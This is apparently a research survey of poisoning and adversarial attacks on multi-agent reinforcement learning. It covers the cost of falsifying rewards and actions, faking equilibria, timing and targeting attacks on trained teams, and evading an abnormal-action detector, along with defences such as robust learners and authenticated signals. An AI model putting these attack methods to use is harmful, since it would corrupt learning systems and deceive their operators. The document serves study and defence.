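| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both agents to choose action 1. Each agent already earns 1 more from this action than from the alternative, whatever the other agent does, so a joint attack has nothing to change and its cost is zero.

A single-learner attack uses only each agent's own actions and rewards, which can make action 2 look better than action 1 even when it earns less against either action by the other agent. Suppose the record has 10 rounds in which both agents chose 1, 10 in which both chose 2, and 90 of each mismatch. Agent 1 then averaged (10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2 when it chose 1, and (90 × 2 + 10 × 0)/100 = 1.8 when it chose 2. To make action 1's average higher, the attacker would have to change agent 1's rewards by more than 60 in total, and agent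 2's by the same amount. Two separate attacks would therefore cost more than 120.

This saving depends on how the agents learn. Agents that can see each other's past actions will notice that action 1 is always better. Agents that consider only their own actions and rewards would choose action 2 based on this record, so the attacker would still incur the cost of 120.

When the target is not already dominant, the offline cost grows in proportion to the amount of data. In the one-step game from the start of this report, the attacker wants both agents to defect, but cooperating is better for each agent by 0.5 if the other cooperates and by 0.4 if the other defects. The attacker has to close both gaps for both agents, which costs about 1.8 for every four rounds of data, one per joint action. Poisoning a dataset of 100 million rounds, with each joint action equally common, would therefore cost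 about 45 million.

An online attacker could report 0 to any agent that cooperates and leave all other rewards alone. Each agent would lose at least 0.1 by departing from the target, so the cost would be at most 20R(T). If regret is √T, that limit is 200,000 over 100 million rounds. The online attack costs much less than the offline one because the agents soon stop cooperating. In short runs, the online attack can cost more. For 400 rounds, the offline cost is 180 and the online cost is at most 400.

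Wu and colleagues also found games in which the offline cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. When each agent has two actions, an attacker may have to close 4 gaps for two agents and 5,120 for ten. However, the data set must contain every joint action at least once, and the number of joint actions also grows exponentially. If each appears equally often, the average change per recorded reward in these examples stays at about b for any number of agents, so the total cost is higher for a group only because its data set is larger.

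### Faking a Nash equilibrium

Some attackers do not need to make the target actions dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies two-player zero-sum games, where the attacker only needs to make the target a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player loses by departing from it alone. In these games, a strict Nash equilibrium is always the only equilibrium, so the attacker only has to compare the target with joint actions in which exactly one player departs. If each player has ten actions, the target and these alternatives make up 19 of the 100 joint actions, and the rest need not appear in the data.

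Suppose the attacker wants both rock-paper-scissors players to choose Rock, and the data contain one record of each of the five relevant joint actions. A player that switches alone to Paper wins 1. The attacker changes this win to a loss of 0.01 in two records, one for each player. The total cost is 2.02, compared with 4 for a cruder attack that changes each win to a loss of 1.

Wu and colleagues also compared their attack with the dominance attack in matching pennies, using randomly generated rewards. With 100 records of each joint action, their attack cost 99 on average, compared with 198 for the dominance attack.

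But this factor of two probably comes from a difference in how the costs are counted. In a zero-sum game, one number determines both players' rewards, and the cost of the Nash attack includes a change to that number once. The cost of the dominance attack appears to include the change to each player's reward separately. Counted that way, each attack costs about 198.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one record of each joint action and both players' rewards counted, the Nash attack costs about 4 and the dominance attack about 6. The dominance attack costs more because it also has to make Rock better than Scissors against an opponent that plays Paper, which is unnecessary if the opponent plays Rock.

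The shortcut does not work in every game. The stag hunt, for example, has two strict equilibria, one in which both agents hunt and one in which both gather. An attacker also cannot fake an equilibrium in which players randomise, because small errors in the players' estimates would change the probabilities. Wu and colleagues' 2023 method can install such equilibria because it modifies the game's rewards directly.

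*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires every new payoff to come from a fixed list, such as win, lose and tie, since unusual values would attract attention. Three different values are enough to make any pair of actions the only equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. If the game doesn't have to be zero-sum, two values are enough to make a target dominant.

An example from Han and colleagues shows why offline and online costs should be counted separately. The first player's payoffs are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row, and the designer wants the players to choose the top left cell. The designer can raise the first player's payoff in that cell to 1 or lower the payoff below it to −1. Han and colleagues assign both changes a cost of 1. Online, an attacker would pay for the first change in every round in which the players comply, but for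 the second only when the first player deviates from the target.

### When a group is easier to mislead

A single learner that keeps exploring will eventually return to its best policy after an attacker leaves, but a group can get stuck in a worse outcome. In the stag hunt, two agents earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather, while an agent that hunts alone earns 0 and its partner earns 4. If false rewards push each agent's rate of hunting below two thirds, gathering becomes the better choice on the true rewards. Agents that respond to recent experience will then keep gathering after the attack ends, and each will earn 3 less per round than if both hunted. The attacker's total cost stays fixed, although Zhang and colleagues' result on fixed budgets means that the attacker cannot rely on this with every no-regret learner.

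A group of separate learners can also be easier to mislead than one program that controls the same team. Ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. A central program that treats these as unrelated has to try each of them in every state, and the attacker must correct every trial of a non-target action. Ten separate learners have only 20 actions to try between them.

Groups are also vulnerable to a kind of deception that has no single-learner counterpart. In *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is one of the players and lies only about its own rewards. In one game, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The victim earns 1 for up and right or for down and left, and otherwise nothing. The attacker earns 5 for up and left, and otherwise nothing.

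A victim that knows this expects the attacker to go left, so it chooses down, and the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim chooses up, and the attacker goes left and gets a reward of 5. This attack has zero cost under Liu and Lai's formula because it doesn't alter the victim's actions or rewards. It works only on a victim that reasons about other players' interests. A victim that learns only from its own rewards would soon find that up gives it no reward, and switch to down.

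## Small-budget attacks on trained neural-network teams

The guarantees so far do not cover deep reinforcement learning, in which agents learn with neural networks, so only experiments can show whether small attacks work on such learners. Most experiments on teams attack networks that have finished training. These test-time attacks do not change what the agents have learned, so the team plays as well as before once the attack stops.

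### False rewards for a single network

The best evidence about attacks during training comes from single learners. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) falsified the rewards of neural-network learners in eight simulated control tasks. The attacker didn't know the learning algorithm or how the task worked, and had limits on the number of altered steps, the size of each change and the total change per episode.

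Xu and colleagues compared three attackers. The first picks a random action in each state and penalises any action close to it. The second picks a random policy and penalises any action not close to the one that policy would take. The third, a baseline, changes rewards at random moments. The table shows results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Each score is the learner's best at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, both learners scored about 3,500.

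| Largest share of steps altered | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one action discouraged | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, all but one action discouraged | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| TD3, random moments | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| SAC, one action discouraged | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, all but one action discouraged | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| SAC, random moments | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |

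Discouraging one action at 0.1 percent of steps had little effect, but doing so at 1 percent nearly destroyed TD3's performance. The same number of changes at random steps had almost no effect. A larger budget did not always help the attacker that discouraged all but one action. This attacker penalises most of what a new learner tries, so it may use up its budget too early.

Like Liu and Lai's, the two successful attackers leave rewards alone when the learner does what they want. In another task, MountainCar, Xu and colleagues confirmed that the learner rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. By contrast, an attacker that reverses the sign of every reward makes the worst policy look best, but it has to interfere at every step. With a limit of 1 percent, it lowered TD3's score only to 3,157.

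The 1 percent figure understates the size of the attack. Each change in Hopper was 25 points, while the average reward per step ranges from 0 to about 4 depending on the policy. Over 600,000 steps, an attacker that uses its whole allowance makes 6,000 such changes, or 150,000 points in total. If 4 were the full range of rewards, Liu and Lai's formula would count a 4-point change as one unit, and the attack would total 37,500 units, or about 6 percent of the number of steps. In the other seven tasks, each change was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the task's range of average reward per step. An operator who knew the normal rewards could probably spot such changes.

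The attacks also failed in some cases, such as a lunar landing task with one version of Q-learning. They were designed only to lower the score, and Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that the attacks cannot install a policy the attacker chooses.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to Liu and Lai's problem because its attacker has target actions. It limits the total change to rewards to (δ + p) · T · Δ, where T is the number of steps, Δ is the largest single change, δ bounds how far the learner's actions are from the best ones on average, and p is the probability that learning fails. If δ + p is 0.02, the limit is 2 percent of the total change from making the largest change at every step.

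This limit grows more slowly than T only if δ + p shrinks as the run gets longer. But a deep learner that picks a random action in 5 percent of steps keeps departing from the target at a fixed rate, so the attack cost grows in proportion to T.

### Attacks while a team is learning

There is much less evidence about attacks on teams during training. The closest experiment is in *Model and Method*, where Wu and colleagues disguised altered actions as exploration. They chose the alterations by modelling how each would change the stored experience the networks learn from, and how that would affect the team's performance. The attack disrupted the balance between trying new actions and using those that already worked.

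*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo et al., 2022) includes both actions and rewards in its tests of teams playing StarCraft, a video game in which two armies fight. Many leading algorithms did badly in every respect tested. Andam and colleagues also list a 2023 attack by Zheng and colleagues that changes observations during training. No experiment on a neural-network team seems to have measured how many false rewards or actions an attacker needs to install a policy of their choosing.

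### A few changed actions per match

*Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Zhang, 2022), an early test-time study, reported that a team can fail when an attacker changes the actions of 1 agent in 8, or acts in 3 of 40 steps. The teams had already finished training. Only the attacker was still learning, and it received a penalty for each action it changed. Andam and colleagues nevertheless class this as a training-time attack.

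Hu and Zhang tested teams trained with QMIX, a standard method for cooperative agents, on several StarCraft maps. They trained each attack five times, dropped the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and measured the rest over 1,000 matches. The table gives typical results.

| Team | Agents attacked | Win rate before | Win rate under attack | Changed actions per match | Steps per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
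| 3 identical units | 1 | 97% | 0% | 4 | 23 |
| 8 identical units | 1 | 88% | 0.1–0.2% | 5–7 | 27 |
| 9 mixed units | the one large unit | 99.5% | 0.3% | 3.5 | 46 |
| 9 mixed units | 2 smaller units | 99.5% | 48–50% | 30 | 110 |
| 25 identical units | 1 | 98% | 68–71% | 30–45 | 47–56 |
| 25 identical units | 5 | 98% | 16–19% | 19 | 56–59 |

The two well-known figures seem to come from different tests. The team of eight lost to an attacker that made five to seven changes in 27 steps. The result for the large unit in the team of nine is the closest to "3 of 40".

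The damage depends heavily on which agents the attacker can reach. In the mixed team, 3.5 changes to the large unit did far more damage than 30 changes to two smaller ones. In the team of 25, a single agent had limited influence even when the attacker controlled it most of the time. Spreading 19 changes over five agents, about 1.3 percent of the team's choices in a match, was much more effective than making 30 to 45 changes to one. The changes also have to come at the right moments, because random actions for the same five agents at a similar rate left the win rate at 96.5 percent.

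### Choosing the moment, the agent and the message

A simple rule is to attack when the agent sees a large difference between its best and worst actions. Hu and Zhang give an example of why this can fail. An agent on its way to a reward of 50 passes two decision points, A and B. A wrong move at A lowers the best reward still available to 48, while a wrong move at B lowers it only to 49, so an attacker following the rule would choose A. But after a wrong move at B, the agent eventually reaches a choice where one more wrong move yields −100. An attacker with two changes should therefore use them at B and at that last choice. The agent's estimates don't reflect this risk because they are calculated as if it will play well from then on. Against the large unit in the mixed team, the simple rule left the win rate at 46 percent with 5.8 changes per match, while the learned attack cut it to 0.3 percent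 with 3.5.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied the same choice for attacks on messages between agents. They overlook Hu and Zhang when they write that nobody had considered the timing of attacks on teams before. Their attacker has full knowledge of the agents' networks and alters some of the messages one agent receives. It calculates how strongly each message affects the receiving agent's decision, and uses this to choose which messages to alter, for which agent, and when. They tested attacks in about 25, 50 and 75 percent of steps.

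In the hardest test, up to 20 vehicles had to cross four junctions while sharing everything they observed. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per episode. One version of the new attack raised this to 11.9 when it acted in a quarter of the steps and to 18.0 when it acted in half, but only to 14.1 when it acted in three quarters.

Standen and colleagues also combined the same method of altering messages with two older timing rules, and the results show how much the choice of moment and agent matters. An attacker that used the gap between the best and worst actions, the rule that Hu and Zhang criticised, caused 22 collisions when it acted in three quarters of steps. An attacker that used a ratio of action values changed the vehicle's decision every time but caused only 0.17 collisions, so most of those changes evidently made no difference to safety. How often an attack changes an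 agent's action is therefore a poor measure of harm, although Liu and Lai's loss would count those changes if the attacker's target had been correct driving.

The choice of message mattered less. Picking the most influential messages instead of random ones usually gave a small improvement, and in the large traffic test it sometimes gave none. The full set of new methods improved on the older ones in 15 of 30 scenarios.

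Teams that had learned a code with only four possible messages were much harder to disrupt. No attack caused more than 0.67 collisions in the large traffic test, compared with 0.16 normally. In two games where agents hunt prey, no attack significantly reduced the number caught. Standen and colleagues tested only one such code, so this may not hold for other learned codes.

Some attacks improved the team's performance. In a navigation game, altering messages in a quarter of steps raised the reward of an observation-sharing team from 1.56 to about 2. The agents had apparently settled on a mediocre policy, and the disturbance moved them to something better. This contradicts the attack's assumption that a trained agent can identify its worst actions.

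### Attackers that cannot see inside the networks

Andam and colleagues asked how much an attacker can do if it sees only the agents' observations, and not their actions, rewards or networks. Their method exploits the team's need to see the situation the same way. A separate network learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. The attacker then makes small changes to the observations so that these predictions fail and the agents no longer agree on, for example, which enemy is weakest.

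The attack was tested on 22 tasks, including foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. Watching 1,000 steps was enough to prepare an effective attack, and watching up to 100,000 gave no consistent improvement. Once the attack began, it changed the agents' observations at every step. It remained strong when it targeted at least half of the agents.

In a simpler version, the attacker pushes each agent's observation in a different fixed direction without reading the observations. This often did as much damage in the foraging and warehouse tasks as an attack that first learned to imitate the team, but in several StarCraft tasks it was hardly better than random noise.

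Most of these results measure lost reward, but Andam and colleagues also measured episode length. In one foraging task, the strongest attack lengthened episodes by 286 percent, while in another, a weak attack shortened them by almost 10 percent.

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can choose a new victim at every step. It trains stand-in networks to copy the team's behaviour, and another network to learn which agent to mislead and into which action. The attacker doesn't need access to the team's real networks, but it must practise against the team beforehand and see how well the team does. "Black-box" therefore means something different here than in Liu and Lai's work.

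In the main tests, the attacker acted at every step but on only one agent at a time. The attack cut the win rate of a StarCraft team of eight from 100 percent to 0, and that of a team of 27 from 94 percent to 28. Against the larger team, an attacker that always targeted the same agent's observations reduced the win rate only to 47 percent, and one that directly controlled a fixed agent's actions reduced it to 39. Random changes to all 27 agents reduced it to 23 percent, slightly lower than the adaptive attack did, but those changes were about twice as large. The adaptive attack was nearly as effective against teams that had trained to withstand attacks.

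Chen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting abnormal actions. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.36 for the adaptive attack on the team of 27 and 0.91 for the random changes to all agents. It scored between 0.57 and 0.67 against the adaptive attack on the smaller StarCraft and football teams, so a single misled agent is harder to find in a larger group.

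*SAJA* (2025) changes both observations and actions. Like the mixed attack, it uses two kinds of change, but it targets a trained team.

### More agents or larger changes

Some teams learn to earn rewards while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines how much an attacker can raise that cost by altering what some agents observe. The attacker knows the networks and accounts for the other agents' attempts to limit the damage.

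They prove that attacking m agents at one step raises the expected safety cost by at most

2m²εLc · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the largest allowed change to an observation, L measures how sharply the agents' policies react to such changes, and c limits how much one agent can affect the cost. p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and γ discounts later costs. Doubling ε doubles this limit, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. For attacks that last a whole episode, the limit has another term that grows with m³ε².

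This is only an upper limit, and the measured damage grew much more slowly than the square of m. In a task where six agents jointly control simulated robot hands, Zhu and colleagues attacked one, two or three randomly chosen agents, with ε = 0.06. The table shows how much the version of the attack aimed at safety costs increased those costs, for four ways of training the team.

| Training method | Cost without attack | Added by 1 agent | Added by 2 agents | Added by 3 agents |
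|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

The values in the last of the three columns were between 1.6 and 3.2 times those in the first. Growth with the square of m would have made them nine times as large, so the added cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents or more slowly. Results also varied a lot between episodes.

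Attacking more agents helped the attacker more reliably than making larger changes. With two or three agents under attack, the effect was strongest at around ε = 0.06, and larger changes did not consistently do more harm. In a running task with six agents, the safety cost for all four training methods rose with the number of agents attacked.

An operator who watched only the team's reward would have missed these attacks. With three agents under attack, the MAPPO-Lag team's average reward was 627, slightly above its usual 619, while its safety cost rose from 0 to 21. Random noise of the same maximum size caused no safety cost for this team.

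### Why these numbers are not attack costs

The studies limit different things, as the table shows, and none of them uses Liu and Lai's formula.

| Study | When | Steps attacked | Agents attacked | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Training | Up to 1 percent in the best-known Hopper result | The only learner | Rewards, by a fixed large amount |
| Hu and Zhang | After training | 3.5 of 46 in the mixed team | 1 of 9 | Actions |
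| Standen and colleagues | After training | About 25, 50 or 75 percent | One at a time | Messages, within a size limit |
| Andam and colleagues | After training | All | All, or a chosen subset | Observations, within a size limit |
| Chen and colleagues | After training | All in the main tests | One at a time | Observations, kept as close to the originals as possible |
| Zhu and colleagues | After training | All | 1 to 3 of 6 in the table above | Observations, within a size limit |

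Liu and Lai's formula counts only changes to actions and rewards, so an attack on observations or messages has zero cost, however many agents it affects. One could extend the formula to count these changes, but the cost of attacking at every step would still be proportional to T.

Hu and Zhang's attack has a cost under the formula because it changes actions. The agents no longer learn, so the attacker has to repeat the changes in every match. At 3.5 changes per match, the attack would make 35 million changes over 10 million matches, and the share of altered steps would never fall. A few changes to a trained team's actions are enough to spoil a single match, but an attacker who wants lasting control may do better to interfere with learning.

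The attackers' goals also differ. A team can lose a match in many ways, and a test-time attacker can use whichever is easiest at the moment, whereas Liu and Lai's attacker has to make every agent choose one particular action in nearly every step. A slightly different input can also make a neural network choose a completely different action. Attacks that make small changes to observations exploit this weakness, which small tabular games lack.

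Xu and colleagues' experiments are the most comparable because they change rewards during learning. But each task had only one run length, so the results for a 1 percent budget do not show how the required number of changes grows with run length. Runs of several lengths would be needed to test whether the smallest successful budget falls as a share of all steps as runs get longer.

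## Learning algorithms that resist attack and the lower limits on cost

A defender can change the learning algorithm, check some of the signals, or secure the channels that carry them. Most of the theory concerns learning algorithms for a single agent. This theory also gives a lower limit on the cost of any attack that works on every good learner, because such an attack must work on the most resistant one.

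### Discounting suspicious data

Corruption-robust algorithms aim to lose only a little performance when some of their data are false. Their guarantees depend on C, the total size of the false changes, and they measure regret on the true rewards. (Liu and Lai's attack bounds measure regret on the rewards that the agents receive.)

Suppose a learner's regret is at most √T + C² over T = 10 million rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. Without an attack, C is 0 and the bound is about 3,200. If C is 1,000, the bound is about 1 million, a tenth of the maximum possible regret. Once C reaches 3,200, the bound exceeds that maximum and guarantees nothing. For the same C, a bound of √T + C would still limit regret to about 6,400.

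He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieve the second kind of bound for one-step problems in which an action's average reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their learner gives each reward a weight when it estimates how good the actions are:

weight = min( 1, α / uncertainty about the action )

The uncertainty falls as the learner gathers data on an action. If the actions have no features in common and α is 0.1, the first reward from a new action gets a weight of about 0.1, and rewards from that action get full weight only after about 180 tries. A false reward can therefore do little damage early on, when it would otherwise do the most. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the idea to problems with several steps.

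The learner has to choose α in advance, and α should be smaller when the expected corruption is larger. If α is set for a total corruption of C̄ and the true total C is no larger, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, there is no useful guarantee.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a method that does not need to know the amount of corruption, C, in advance. The method runs several learners side by side, each prepared for a different amount of corruption, and compares their results to find which ones have underestimated it. In problems with finitely many states and actions, its regret is of order √T + C for both false rewards and altered transitions. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), a matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on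 that rate.

### Corruption before or after the action

If Wei and colleagues' bound covered the kind of attacker Liu and Lai consider, no low-cost attack could work. If an attack's cost grew more slowly than T, the learner's regret would too, so the learner would still settle on its truly best policy.

The reason is how they count corruption. Their adversary must choose its changes before it sees the learner's action, and C adds up the largest change it prepared in each round, whether or not the learner triggers it. Suppose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.5, and the attacker reports 0 whenever the learner picks the better one. If the learner picks it 10,000 times in 10 million rounds, the attacker changes rewards by a total of 9,000. But it had a change of 0.9 ready in every round, so C is 9 million, and the bound is correct but offers no protection.

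Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that letting the attacker wait until the learner has acted is equivalent to counting only the changes to actions the learner takes, which is how Liu and Lai count attack cost.

Waiting to see which action the learner takes especially helps an attacker against learners like EXP3.P, which see only the reward of that action. To make up for seeing some actions rarely, these learners divide each reward by the probability of choosing the action. If that probability is 1 percent, changing the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100. An attacker who can't wait would have to commit to this change in about 100 rounds for it to take effect once, while one who can wait makes it only when the learner chooses the action.

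In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) designed a learner without this weakness for one-step problems whose true rewards may also change from round to round. Its estimates do not depend on dividing by small probabilities, and its regret is of order √(dT log A) + dC for A actions, up to logarithmic factors. The learner requires the value of C in advance.

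### Why √T is a lower limit

The lower limit on attack cost comes from Rangi and colleagues, who proposed the mixed attack for a single learner. They use a bound of √T + C² that does cover an attacker who sees the action first. Their argument has three steps:

- Without an attack, a learner with this bound has regret of order √T, so it is one of the good learners that a general attack has to defeat.
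- If the attack cost grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and so does the learner's regret on the true rewards.
- If the target policy is worse than the best one by a fixed amount per episode, following it in a fixed share of episodes would make that regret grow in proportion to T. The learner therefore follows the target in a vanishing share of episodes, and the attack fails.

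For example, an attack with a cost of T^0.4 would make about 630 units of changes over 10 million episodes. C² would then be about 400,000, or 4 percent of the number of episodes, and this share falls as the run gets longer. The mixed attack's cost is of order √T, so no attack that works on all such learners can have a cost that grows more slowly, apart from logarithmic factors.

Rangi and colleagues attribute the √T + C² bound to an algorithm called BARBAR-RL. But the paper they cite, *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021), proves it for a different algorithm, BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL. BARBAR-RL protects only against an attacker who commits before seeing the learner's policy. It chooses policies at random so that it can later correct early mistakes, and an attacker who sees each choice can defeat this. BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL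 permanently discards policies that do badly, but only after allowing a wide margin for corruption. The argument works once BRUTEPOLICYELIMINATION-RL is substituted for BARBAR-RL.

The two papers also count changes differently. Changing one action can alter both the average reward and the probabilities of the next state, which adds at most about 3 to Chen and colleagues' total. This difference affects the constants but not the rate.

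The algorithm is hardly usable in practice, because its computing time grows with the number of policies. A learner with eight states, two actions and six steps has 2⁴⁸ policies, about 280 trillion. For 10 million episodes, the part of the algorithm's regret bound that does not depend on corruption is about 50 million, before constants and logarithmic factors, while the most the learner could lose is 60 million. The lower limit therefore holds in theory for long runs, but it does not show that an attacker would have to make thousands of changes to attack any learner in use today.

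The evidence is better for one-step problems. The learner from He et al. runs quickly. With C̄ set to √T, its regret stays of order d√T under any attack whose cost is less than √T.

### Resistance makes learning slower

A defender could prepare for much more corruption than √T. With C̄ = T^(3/4), He and colleagues' learner would withstand total corruption of about 178,000 over 10 million rounds, instead of 3,200. But its regret bound without any attack would rise by a similar factor, because the learner also discounts uncorrupted data.

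He et al. prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a learner's regret without corruption is at most R in every problem, then in some problem, corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. Liu and Lai's upper limits on attack cost are also proportional to the learner's regret. A learner can therefore raise the attack cost only by learning more slowly.

The trade-off also explains why some attacks cost much less than √T, a limit that applies only to attacks that must work on every good learner. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can steer any one-step learner whose regret grows only like log T when one action is clearly best, at an expected cost of order log T. It also shows that the cost of defeating UCB, a standard learner of this kind, cannot grow more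 slowly than log T. UCB keeps trying every action whatever rewards it receives, at least about 15 times in 10 million rounds with two actions, so the attacker has to keep correcting it.

### What carries over to a group

The lower limit extends to multiple agents by an argument that is not in these papers. A Markov game may consist of m separate problems, in which no agent affects another. If each agent runs the resistant learner and the target is bad for all of them, the attack cost is at least of order √T per agent, or m√T in total. The mixed attack's upper limit grows at the same rate in m and T, so in such games a better attack could reduce the cost only by constant and logarithmic factors.

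The protection carries over less well, because under a single-agent guarantee any change in the environment counts as corruption, including changes caused by teammates. In the first table's game, an agent that cooperates earns 1 if its partner cooperates and 0.5 if its partner defects. A partner that defects in 6,400 rounds while it is still learning therefore adds 3,200 to C without any attacker. Over 10 million rounds, this exceeds the allowance of √T, which is about 3,162.

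*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves that agents learning from fixed data can have some protection. The attacker inspects the records of past play and replaces a share ε of them with anything. The learner uses a form of regression that tolerates outliers, and makes its pessimistic value estimates more cautious to allow for corruption.

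The paper measures error by how much the two players together could gain by changing their policies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. With d features, H steps and a fraction ε of the records corrupted, no method can guarantee an error below order Hdε, however many records it has. The paper's method comes within a factor of H of this limit if the corrupted data still cover all the features well. If only the clean data had adequate coverage, its error bound depends on √ε instead. With one record in 10,000 corrupted, √ε is 1 percent, a hundred times ε. If the learner has neither good coverage nor knowledge of ε, it cannot in general find an equilibrium.

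The coverage requirement is the main obstacle to using such results against an online attack, because the attacker influences which data exist as well as what they contain. Suppose the mixed attack has made the agents comply in 99.9 percent of steps. Only 0.1 percent of the records are false, but they are the only records of steps in which the agents did not comply, so the data contain no reliable evidence about the alternatives.

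*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) gives a guarantee for a team that learns during play. A central program plans every agent's actions, but an attacker controls a fixed, unknown subset of the agents and can replace their actions after seeing the plan. The program sees the true rewards and states, but not the executed actions. It tries to find the plan that does best under the worst possible replacements, without learning which agents are compromised.

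With S states and A joint actions, the program's regret over K episodes, measured against the replacements that actually occur, is of order H²S√(AK). For three can-collecting robots over 10 million episodes, this is about 2.6 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 4 percent of the largest possible team reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Guaranteeing safety against replacements that have not happened yet is harder. Suppose a team has two equally good plans, and the compromised agent could ruin one of them but has so far done nothing. The team cannot tell which plan is safe. Sun and Wang use two such indistinguishable cases to prove that the shortfall in worst-case performance can grow in proportion to K, even if the team has no regret about what actually happened.

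This guarantee doesn't stop Liu and Lai's attacks. If the attacker can replace every agent's action, all plans have the same worst case, so the best worst-case plan offers no protection. The mixed attack also falsifies rewards, which Sun and Wang assume to be true. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also studies online multi-agent learning, but its regret measures performance under worst-case changes to the environment, not resistance to false rewards.

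An attacker may also act as another player instead of altering signals. For this case, Nguyen-Tang and Arora found learning algorithms with policy regret of order √T, provided that the opponent has limited memory, always follows the same rule and responds similarly to similar policies. A fixed attack rule could meet these conditions, but an attacker who knows about the defence could choose to violate them.

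### Training teams to cope with disruption

The usual defence for teams of neural-network agents is to train them under simulated attacks. This does not guarantee protection against other kinds of attack, so its value has to be judged by experiment. A recent example is IBAL, the method in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

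IBAL simulates a breakdown in coordination, whereas earlier methods mostly simulate attacks that push agents toward low-value actions. It repeatedly splits the team into two groups and estimates how much information the first group's actions carry about what the second group sees and does. The simulated attacker then hides the parts of the first group's observations that depend most on the second group, and alters actions to make the groups less coordinated. The team trains under these conditions with a standard algorithm.

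In a StarCraft example with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, the method hid 35 components of the agent's observation. As intended, these largely matched the components that described its teammates. Lee and colleagues report that IBAL teams outperformed teams from earlier robust-training methods under a range of attacks, and by a substantial margin when some agents were missing.

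This is evidence of protection against attacks on observations and actions after training, but not against an attacker who falsifies rewards while the team is learning. IBAL treats the simulated attack as part of the environment and trains the agents to earn as much reward as possible there. If the rewards are false, this training leads the agents toward the behavior the attacker wants.

### Checking and securing the signals

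Liu and Lai's attacks all depend on changing signals unnoticed, so protecting the signals may be a better defense than making the learner more cautious. Rangi and colleagues' 2021 paper proves that verifying a small number of rewards can protect a learner in one-step problems. One of their learners verifies every reward until it has worked out which action is best, then commits to that action and ignores all later rewards. It needs on the order of (log T)/gap² checks, where T is the number of rounds and gap is the difference in average reward between the best action and the next best. For two actions with a gap of 0.1, this is about 1,600 checks in 10 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee holds however many unverified rewards the attacker changes.

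Verifying rewards does not expose changed actions, so the defender also has to know which action the environment carried out.

A standard way to protect a message is to attach a code computed from its contents and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for a false message. The code should also cover the episode and step, or the attacker could resend an old reward. The table shows how this protection would affect Liu and Lai's three attacks, assuming the keys stay secret.

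| Safeguard | η-gap (rewards) | d-portion (actions) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject rewards outside the normal range | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Authenticate rewards | Blocked | No effect | Agents become indifferent, so the attacker may have to replace actions forever |
| Authenticate actions | No effect | Blocked | Becomes a reward-only attack, which fails for some targets |
| Authenticate reports of executed actions and compare them with the agents' choices | No effect | Exposed | Exposed |

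Protecting both rewards and actions would stop all three attacks. This follows from how the attacks work, but none of the studies above has tested it on a team of learning agents.

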